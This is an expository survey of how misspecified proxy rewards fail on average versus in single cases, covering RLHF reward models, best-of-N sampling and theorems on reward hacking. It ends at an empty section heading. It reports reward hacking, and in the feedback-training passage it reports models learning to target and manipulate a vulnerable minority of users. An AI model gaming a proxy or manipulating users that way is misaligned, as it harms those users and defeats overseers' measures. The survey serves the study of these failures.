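# Proxy failure on average and in a single case: what studies of misspecified rewards measure

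## What it means for a proxy to fail on average or in one case

Designers of AI systems can rarely measure what they want, so they optimize something they can measure instead. For an assistant meant to help people, that might be the rating a trained model gives each answer. For traffic meant to flow, it might be the average speed of the cars. The quantity designers want to be high is the true reward, and the measurable stand-in is the proxy reward. Raising the proxy often raises the true reward, at least at first, which is why people use proxies. Past some point, raising the proxy can lower the true reward. Researchers describe this failure as reward hacking, overoptimization, or a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

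The statement that optimizing some proxy "does harm" can mean that the system gets worse on average over many prompts, tasks or environments, or that it gets worse in one particular case. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

### Rewards, reward models and optimization pressure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high-school students with college admissions, using customers' feedback on which answers are helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most students end up marginally better off, but low-income students, who relied on that advice to see how they could pay for college, end up much worse off. The true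 reward is how much an answer helps the student who asked, and the proxy is a score learned from the customers' feedback.

Developers usually use feedback to shape a language model's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks into three steps. They start with a language model that can already follow users' questions. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. This score is the proxy reward. Developers now also train on automatic checks, such as tests for a piece of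 code. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that a test suite covers only some of a program's requirements, so these checks are proxies too.

Best-of-N sampling optimizes for the same proxy without any training. The chatbot drafts N answers to a student's question, the reward model scores them, and the student sees only the one with the highest score. With N = 1 there is no selection, and a larger N means stronger selection for the proxy.

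Researchers often measure how far optimization has pushed a model by KL divergence, which compares the optimized model's distribution of answers with the starting model's and is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. In RLHF, trainers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence to keep the model near its start. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning takes a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to produce improvement and to produce decline.

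Experimenters can't measure the true reward directly, so they substitute a gold reward, which is a scoring model or check that stands in for it. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. "Harm" in such an experiment means harm as measured by the gold model. Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures and not to treat it as an oracle, which seems the right standard.

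### The effect in one instance, and four claims about many

Take one instance, for now a single prompt x. Let R be the true reward, Y the model's answer and k the optimization pressure, such as the number of samples or of training steps. The per-instance effect is

Δ(x, k) = E[R(x, Y) at pressure k] − E[R(x, Y) at pressure 0]

where E is the mean over the answers the model might give. If Δ is negative, optimization has made things worse for that prompt.

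Causal statistics has a similar quantity. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) defines an individual treatment effect as a person's outcome with some change minus the same person's outcome without it, and asks what fraction of people the change harms. For people, this fraction is generally unknowable because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change. If half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the redesign may have affected no one, or it may have made one half start clicking and the other half stop.

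An experimenter can run a language model on the same prompt at zero pressure and at pressure k, as many times as she likes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) contrasts this with human subjects, who cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. So when a paper on reward models reports only an average over prompts, it is usually by choice, since the effect on each prompt could also have been measured. But when the true reward is an effect on real users' lives, the experimenter cannot rerun the same case at both pressures.

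Given a distribution of instances, one might make four different claims about Δ. Even with only ten prompts, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose nine prompts come from students who do not need aid and one comes from a student who does.

| Claim | Condition | Nine gain 1, one loses 5 | Nine gain 0.5, one loses 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on average | mean of Δ is below 0 | false: mean is +0.4 | true: mean is −0.15 |
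| Harm in some share of instances | Δ is below 0 for a stated share | true: 10 percent | true: 10 percent |
| Harm in at least one instance | Δ is below 0 for some x | true | true |
| Harm in every instance | Δ is below 0 for all x | false | false |

In the left-hand case, optimization helped on average, but the student who needed the grant is still 5 units worse off. In the right-hand case, it did harm on average, although nine in ten students improved. Harm in every instance implies every other kind of failure, and harm on average implies harm in at least one instance. Neither implication holds in reverse. An average effect of zero does not rule out harm either. Kallus gives an example with two yes-or-no outcomes in which the mean effect is zero and a quarter of the population is made worse off.

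On a finite list of prompts, saying that one causes harm is nearly the same as saying that some share of them do, since one prompt in ten is 10 percent. In an open-ended population the two claims differ, because a harmful prompt can exist but be so rare that no sample of ordinary traffic contains it.

Some papers report a win rate. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) computes it as the share of prompts on which an answer from the optimized model outscores one from the starting model. If answers did not vary from run to run, the win rate would be 90 percent in both columns of the table, so it would not show which proxy helps on average and which harms.

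The population average depends on who is in the population. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest, for illustration, that 80 percent of users might be high-income. If those users each gain 1 and the remaining 20 percent each lose 5, the mean is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, although the same chatbot scored +0.4 on the ten prompts. The mean turns negative once harmed prompts make up more than a sixth of the traffic, but the mix of traffic does not affect whether a particular prompt gets worse.

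Averaging also requires a common unit. The sign of Δ is enough to show whether results on a prompt got worse, but weighing a gain of 1 against a loss of 5 assumes that the units match. Reward models supply such a unit only in part. In standard training, the difference between two answers' scores determines the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. The constant cancels in Δ, which compares answers to the same prompt. Δ then reflects a difference in odds of preference, which can be the same for two prompts with very different stakes. A student may be just as sure which of two essay tips she prefers as another student is about wanting to hear of the grant, even though the grant matters far more.

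Experiments have also found harm confined to a small minority. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If each vulnerable user lost 5 units, the average over all users would fall by only 0.1, and a gain of about 0.1 to each of the other users would cancel that drop.

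### What a study averages over

So far the instance has been a prompt, and the average has run over prompts. Most published averages run over several things at once.

The innermost layer is the model's own randomness. A language model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and Wang separates the variance this causes from the variance between questions:

total variance = variance of the expected score across questions + mean variance within a question

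Wang compares models in pairs and finds that the within-question part is typically the larger one. Anyone measuring Δ on a single prompt therefore needs many answers from before optimization and many from after, because one of each gives very little information.

Wahi defines true and proxy performance as means over prompts and answers together. KL divergence is also averaged over prompts, so an average of 0.1 could mean a divergence of 10 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

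In reinforcement learning outside language models, the instance is more often an environment and its proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied nine such pairs and saw sudden drops in true reward on four of them as they made the agents more capable. Within each environment, the true reward is already an average. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it in the usual way, as the expected sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less.

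A proxy also depends on the random seeds used to train it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models performed almost identically on held-out preference data. The mid-sized ones, for example, judged summaries with a mean accuracy of 69.3 percent and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. A finding about the proxy learned from a dataset therefore applies either to one trained model or to an average over many, and the two can differ a lot under optimization.

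Averaging can also be over users, and some of it happens inside the proxy. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. If 80 percent of students gain 1 from an answer that leaves out the grant and 20 percent lose 5, the reward model ranks that answer above one that mentions the grant, even though the mean effect on students is −0.2.

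Last, the designer may not know exactly what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function she writes for certain training scenarios as evidence about her real goal. One can then average a proxy's effects over the goals she might have. A proxy may do harm on that average but none under the goal she actually has.

The order of these steps can matter. The same problem arises in medical trials that randomize whole groups of patients, for which *CRT-Estimands Framework* distinguishes pooling everyone before comparing treatments from comparing within each group and then averaging. The two methods give the same result for a plain difference in means if the weights are the same throughout, but they can give different results for a share or a ratio. For example, if the numbers in the table are the values of ten equally likely answers to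 a single prompt, and the starting model's answers are always worth zero, the expected effect is +0.4. The prompt therefore doesn't count as harmed, even though 10 percent of the answers do.

"A single case" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean one conversation, prompt, user, environment, training run or deployed product. A claim about a deployed product may describe an average over millions of prompts, and even a claim about one prompt describes an average over the model's random answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on one prompt with 60,000 answers, and plots an expected value over those answers. The paper's larger experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and proxies retrained under four random seeds. Its curves average over prompts as well as answers.

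### Below the peak or below the start

The per-instance effect compares the optimized model with the starting model, whereas much of the literature on overoptimization compares it with the highest true reward reached during optimization. Khalaf and colleagues say that hacking occurs when, beyond some threshold of optimization pressure, the proxy keeps rising but the expected true reward is lower than it was at the threshold. Lambert likewise describes over-optimization as the true objective getting better and then worse. Both definitions describe a drop from the peak. It is a stronger claim that optimization caused harm below baseline, meaning that the true reward ended up lower than it would have been with no optimization.

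Suppose that with 4 samples, each of the ten prompts gains 1 over the unoptimized chatbot, and that with 64 samples, nine still gain 1 but the tenth loses 5. The mean gain falls from 1 to 0.4, so researchers would rightly report overoptimization. Students are still better off on average than with the unoptimized chatbot, but one is much worse off.

Optimization can continue well past the peak in average true reward before that average falls below its starting level. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, the gold reward returns to its starting level only at four times the KL divergence of its peak. If the peak came at a divergence of 2, or about 19 samples, the average would stay above baseline until roughly 8,000 samples. Khalaf and colleagues also describe cases in which the true reward declines from the first step, and others in which it falls at first and later recovers.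 In the second kind, light optimization pushes the true reward below baseline, but heavy optimization may not leave it there.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a score a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, the behavior the designer had in mind. This requirement rules out cases such as maximizing the negative of the true reward and calling the result hacking. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy earns, so merely mediocre results don't count. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use no baseline. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, whether or not the designer started from either policy.

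Whether a proxy has failed can depend on the baseline. In a two-feature example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, maximizing the proxy leads to a state with a true utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at 6 and a small gain for someone who started at 4. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) also note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that further optimization can be counterproductive without leaving the outcome worse than no optimization. For a deployed product, the baseline also depends on what students would have done without the chatbot, since a school counselor might have mentioned the grant.

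A baseline that is correct on average can be wrong for a single prompt. Gao and colleagues shift their scores so that the starting model's mean score across prompts is zero, but on many individual prompts it scores above or below zero. If it scores −2 on one prompt, a score of −0.5 after optimization is an improvement, so each prompt needs its own baseline.

A proxy can also stop tracking the task without any fall in true reward. Wahi reports that in one production system, an automated change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent on how well the stated reasons aligned. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual goal, did not change.

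## Theorems about a fixed proxy in a fixed environment

Some of the best-known theorems about proxy failure describe what optimization does in one environment with one true reward and one proxy, rather than across a population of instances. An instance in this section is therefore an environment together with its proxy. Some of these theorems prove that harm will happen under stated conditions, some prove only that it can happen, and some put a limit on it, depending largely on what each theorem holds fixed and what it lets vary.

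### Features that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers give the system an objective that includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

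A state of the world in this model is a list of numbers, one for each attribute. True utility rises with every attribute. So does a second quantity that must stay within a limit, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot pushes the proxy toward its highest feasible value, but the model does not specify the path it takes.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If content diversity were still above its floor at the end, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on ad revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished. The argument works for any starting state, any path, and any proxy that rises with the attributes it includes. It does not show that anyone is worse off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell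 remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal".

To prove harm, they add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach that level and stay within the cost limit, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach states that either exceed the cost limit or have low utility. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, meaning that the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows.

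Given compactness, for any utility level u, however low, and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, there is a threshold such that if an omitted attribute's lower bound is below it, fully optimizing the proxy brings true utility down to u or lower. Under these conditions, the harm will happen whichever path the robot takes.

In the theorem, u is chosen first, and the floor must then be low enough for that u. In any one world the floors are already set, and true utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarize their result as arbitrarily low utility from optimizing any incomplete proxy indefinitely, but this describes a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. In a single world, the theorem may imply a large loss, a small one or none.

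The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, then with a suitable proxy, every gain in proxy value brings an equal gain in true utility. They also prove that if the person keeps switching the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources used, a robot that wastes nothing and moves slowly enough will keep increasing true utility until those attributes no longer matter more than the others by that measure. Neth objects that this second remedy requires measuring each attribute and its effect on true utility, and people who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

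### One proxy, two starting points

Neth's two-feature example shows how much the outcome depends on the starting state and the lower bound on each feature. Let x be happiness and y be beauty. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. The feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. True utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

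Maximizing the proxy drives y to zero. That leaves 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25. The process ends there from any starting point, so true utility falls by about 1.75 if the world started at (3, 3) and rises by about 0.25 if it started at (2, 2).

Even from (3, 3), the harm comes late. If the optimizer first uses up the spare resources and then trades beauty for happiness along the limit, utility climbs from 6 to about 6.58 and returns to 6 at (4, 2). It then falls by 1.75 over the last quarter of a unit of x. Stopping at x = 4 would have produced overoptimization but no harm below baseline.

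The floor on beauty (y) keeps the world that started at (2, 2) from ending up worse off. If beauty could fall to −1, optimization would end with a true utility of about 3.29, which is worse than 4. Utility would fall to −10 only if the floor were at about −14.3.

Neth raises two objections to compactness. It is too weak to explain proxy failure, since it holds in this example whether the world starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2), and only one of those worlds gets worse. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states as before, the proxy leads to the same final state, and the world that started at (3, 3) still ends up worse off. But compactness now fails, because every feasible state has a utility above zero and, with the floors ignored, the feasible states are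 unbounded. The second objection seems right, since a theory of proxy failure shouldn't depend on whether things can get infinitely bad.

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Since optimization lowers all the omitted features to their floors, it must then miss the best state, but it can still improve on the starting state. Minimal Balance holds for both (3, 3) and (2, 2).

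Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some feature omitted from the proxy starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they were at the start.

| Start | Floor of y | True utility at start | True utility at the proxy's maximum | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
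| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 | holds |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 | fails |
| (2, 2) | −1 | 4 | 3.29 | holds |

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Under the first theorem, every omitted feature already ends up at its minimum, and the condition adds that any such state is worse than the starting one. The condition is still useful because people can sometimes judge whether it holds in a particular case. Neth imagines a department that maximizes its publication count. The condition holds if no number of extra papers could make up for the papers' significance falling to the minimum, and people can judge that without an exact scale of research success.

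These results all concern the long run. They do not establish how fast the omitted features decline, so they cannot show whether a given amount of optimization is already too much.

### Pairs of policies in the wrong order

Skalse and colleagues assume less about the environment and reach a weaker kind of conclusion. They call a proxy hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies (rules for choosing actions).

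One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the reverse. But if the robot starts with no rooms cleaned, every policy that maximizes the attic-only proxy leaves the owner better off than at the start, and one of them cleans all three rooms.

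Their main theorem is that nearly all proxies are hackable once the set of policies is rich enough. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies. The true reward and the proxy each rise steadily in one direction through this space. Unless the two directions match, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains all the small variations on some policy, that step leads to another policy in the set, and the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

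Looking only at policies that score close to the proxy's maximum does not rule out hacking, since that set also contains small variations in policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, some informative, unhackable proxy exists, even if it does not match the true reward's ranking exactly.

The theorem shows that a bad step exists when the environment and both rewards are fixed. It does not show that training takes the step, or that the step lowers the true reward by much. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest counting only pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by more than some margin, or weighting pairs by how likely training is to encounter them. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimized. The claim about safe optimization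 does not follow from the theorem, which applies equally to the cleaning robot.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment in which the best policy under the proxy is bad under the true reward. An agent can reach a terminal goal with a large reward M, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct everywhere except at an instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. By staying at the instrumental goal, the agent collects M/20 at every step, which is more than the average it would get from pursuing the terminal goal, so it never leaves. Here a small error in the proxy causes severe failure if the agent fully optimizes it, but the proof covers one constructed environment and doesn't show how often real environments resemble it.

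### Small average error and large regret

Developers usually judge a learned reward model by its average error on a set of data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy optimized on a model with low average error can still have high regret, which is the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable true reward. If the data cover every state and action, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But no fixed error above zero is small enough for all data distributions, because optimization can move the policy toward behavior that is rare in the data.

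A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's answers to a prompt is bad, with a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives it 1. The other answers have a true reward of 0.5, and the proxy scores them correctly. The proxy's mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-16 picks a bad answer about 0.16 percent of the time. Best-of-10,000 picks one about 63 percent of the time, and the expected true reward drops from 0.5 to about 0.18.

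Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related result for a fixed prompt. They measure the proxy's mean squared error over the starting model's own answers to that prompt. They also measure coverage, which reflects how readily the starting model produces the answers of some better policy used for comparison. If that better policy always gives one answer, and the starting model gives it 1 percent of the time, the coverage coefficient is 100. For any method of choosing answers, there are a true reward and a proxy for which

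regret ≥ ¼ × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error)

With a coefficient of 100 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the regret in the worst case is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem shows that for each method, some choice of rewards leads to this much regret. It does not imply that a particular reward model does.

Regret also differs from harm. A method can fall 0.25 short of the better policy and still improve on the starting model, so that the per-instance effect is positive. Huang and colleagues also prove that the performance of best-of-N can degrade once N passes a threshold. They construct another selection method, which limits its reliance on high proxy scores, and prove that it avoids this decline.

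### A guarantee relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee relative to the base, or reference, policy from their definition of a proxy. The definition requires a correlation r between the proxy and true rewards, but only over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. In their traffic example, average speed tracks commute times well while cars behave like human drivers. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a highway on-ramp, so the correlation is little evidence of how well average speed tracks commute times when cars do that.

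Their guarantee depends on how far the optimized policy moves from the reference policy. They measure this with the χ² divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. It is zero if the policies visit them equally often, and it grows quickly if the optimized policy favors something the reference policy rarely does. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

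gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the formula guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the proxy gains more than 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy gains 0.9, true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If it gains 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so true reward could fall by as much as 0.125 standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and the same χ², the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.87.

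The inequality holds for every true reward with the stated correlation and every policy that stays within what the reference policy sometimes does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all such true rewards:

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For a proxy gain of 0.9 in the example above, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to about 0.46, but both formulas turn positive at the same value of g. Below that value, some true reward with the same correlation makes the optimized policy worse than the reference policy, so no analysis based on the correlation alone can rule out harm. If the optimized policy does something the reference policy never does, there is no limit to how much worse it can be.

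A designer can measure g and estimate χ², but r involves the true reward, which she cannot observe directly. If she overestimates r, the bound will be too high. The bound can also be too low to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but no permitted policy makes the bound positive.

They also prove that penalizing differences in action at each state cannot give such a guarantee in general. Small changes in action can add up over many steps, as when a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two ways of measuring distance are the same.

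For such a chatbot, though, the "fixed environment" normally includes a distribution of prompts. The true reward in the formula is then an average over prompts, so the bound can be positive even if the chatbot does harm on some of them. A proxy that correlates well with the true reward overall can also correlate badly on a particular group of prompts. Protecting students who ask about the Pell Grant would therefore require applying the theorem to their prompts separately, using the correlation and the divergence on those prompts.

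### Harmful proxies that pass an alignment test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, hold human values fixed and let the proxy vary. In their setup, researchers train an agent, check that its value function is close enough to human values, and then deploy it to optimize the world. Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder brings expected human value down to the lowest possible level, for every starting distribution and every method that meets their definition of optimization. They then look for conditions under which a catastrophic function could pass the check.

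In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, and an agent passes the check if it disagrees with people about no more than a given share of them. Suppose two trains are approaching a junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People value the three safe settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the one that causes a crash at 0. An agent that agrees about the safe settings but values the crash at 1 disagrees about only a quarter of the states, and with enough optimization it will cause the crash. If people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass any check that allows even one disagreement. Twenty switches have about a million possible settings, so the check would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

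The condition is less severe if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic function must differ from people's values on every perfect state, since otherwise an optimizer might choose one. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and people's values take at least three levels, a catastrophic function can pass only if the check allows differences on at least 101 states, or 10.1 percent.

In a continuous world, no such check is strict enough to rule out every harmful proxy. Cross and colleagues consider checks that allow small differences everywhere and larger ones with some small probability. They build a proxy that closely follows human values except for a narrow spike at the worst state. For any check of this kind, the proxy passes if the spike is narrow enough, and an optimizer will end up in that state.

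Their third version returns to the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but the agent's proxy now includes every attribute that people care about and may differ only in the weights. The worst outcome that such a proxy can guarantee depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If some state on the frontier has a human value of η, there is a proxy that will push human value to η or below. In Neth's example, the lowest true utility on the frontier is about 4.25. The proxy 20x + y includes both happiness and beauty, but it has the same maximum as x alone, so including every feature does not prevent the loss for a world that starts at (3, 3).

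In all of these results, a catastrophic function can pass the check, and if the agent has one, enough optimization will do the damage. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how likely training is to produce such a function, and they describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. Estimating that likelihood would require a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. They suggest one that favors simple functions, but note that its probabilities depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

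## Theorems that average over candidate answers, tasks or possible goals

Other theorists draw something at random from a probability distribution and prove what happens to the true reward on average. They might draw an answer, an algorithm, or a situation with its own goal and environment. What the average implies about a single case depends on what they draw.

### True reward plus noise

In the simplest model, an answer's proxy score U is its true reward V plus an error X. Suppose a chatbot drafts many candidate answers to one fixed prompt, so that the only randomness is in which candidate is drawn. Suppose also that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

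If a candidate scores u and has a true reward of v, its error must be u − v. Given the score, the probability density of v is therefore proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − u/2)²) × exp(−u²/4)

The last factor does not involve v, and the one before it is a normal curve with mean u/2 and variance 1/2. Among candidates that score 4, the true reward averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.71.

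So, on average, half of a high score is luck. A developer who expected a candidate that scores 4 to be worth 4 would be disappointed about 99.8 percent of the time. But that candidate is worth less than 0, the average for unselected candidates, only about 0.2 percent of the time. An unselected candidate drawn at random would beat it only about 5 percent of the time.

For other variances, the expected true reward is the score times Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a score of 8.9 is about as rare as a score of 4 was before (roughly one candidate in 430). The expected true reward at that score is only 0.89, and 17 percent of such candidates have a true reward below zero, the average for all candidates. Selection still helps on average, and the expected true reward still rises with the score.

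An error in the proxy is harmful only if it affects which answer is selected. As Wahi points out, a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true reward ranks the answers in the same order as the true reward, so best-of-N sampling with it cannot make the expected true reward decline.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts encountered the same problem when choosing among projects by their estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This expectation averages over the errors in the estimates, while the options themselves can stay fixed.

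Their first example has three options that are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment, since the chosen option is worth zero. Choosing it leaves nobody worse off, because the other two options are also worth zero.

The disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which fixes an error in their simulation, gives a disappointment of 0.54 when the values are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart. With values one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If the three values are −1, 0 and 1, the picks are worth at least 0.46 on average, even if every mistaken pick is the worst option. Choosing at random would average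 0, so the decision maker does better than chance despite being disappointed.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values and rank the options by their expected value given the estimates. In the chatbot example, this halves every score, which removes the expected disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so the user sees the same answer. The remedy changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 5 with an error variance of 4. Their expected true rewards are 2 and 1, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice.

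### When extreme errors are common

So far the errors have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score may be almost entirely error.

Suppose half of a chatbot's candidate answers are good (true reward 1) and half are useless (true reward 0). The error is independent of the true reward, and the developer keeps only answers whose score reaches a threshold t. A good answer passes if its error is at least t − 1, and a useless one passes if its error is at least t. The table gives the mean true reward of the answers that pass, which is also the share of them that are good. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds any x above 1 with probability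 1/x³.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With normal errors, an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as common as an error of at least 10, so a good answer whose true value is one unit higher than a bad answer's is far more likely to reach a threshold of 10. With power-law errors the ratio is only 1.4, and at a threshold of 100 the one-unit advantage makes almost no difference.

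El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several distributions. They draw proposals at random, such as research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network, and keep the fraction with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between proxy and goal among the proposals kept falls to about zero, and strong if it turns negative.

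When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, exponential errors produce the weak version, in which the expected goal rises to a plateau and further selection neither helps nor harms. Power-law errors produce the strong version, in which the expected goal rises, then falls sharply back to its value without selection. If goal and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. When the goal does, the proxy tracks the goal very closely among the top candidates.

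El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 percent of candidates can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is loose, as their own examples show. In one example with two power laws, it would put the limit at about one candidate in 256, but results start to decline only at about one in four million.

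The average true reward does not fall below its starting level in any of these cases. If the error is independent of the true reward, a better candidate needs less error in its favor to pass a threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Selection therefore shifts the distribution of true rewards upward or, if the error eliminates the whole benefit of optimization, leaves it unchanged. The same argument applies to best-of-N, and it also shows that selection cannot increase the share of bad picks.

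### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

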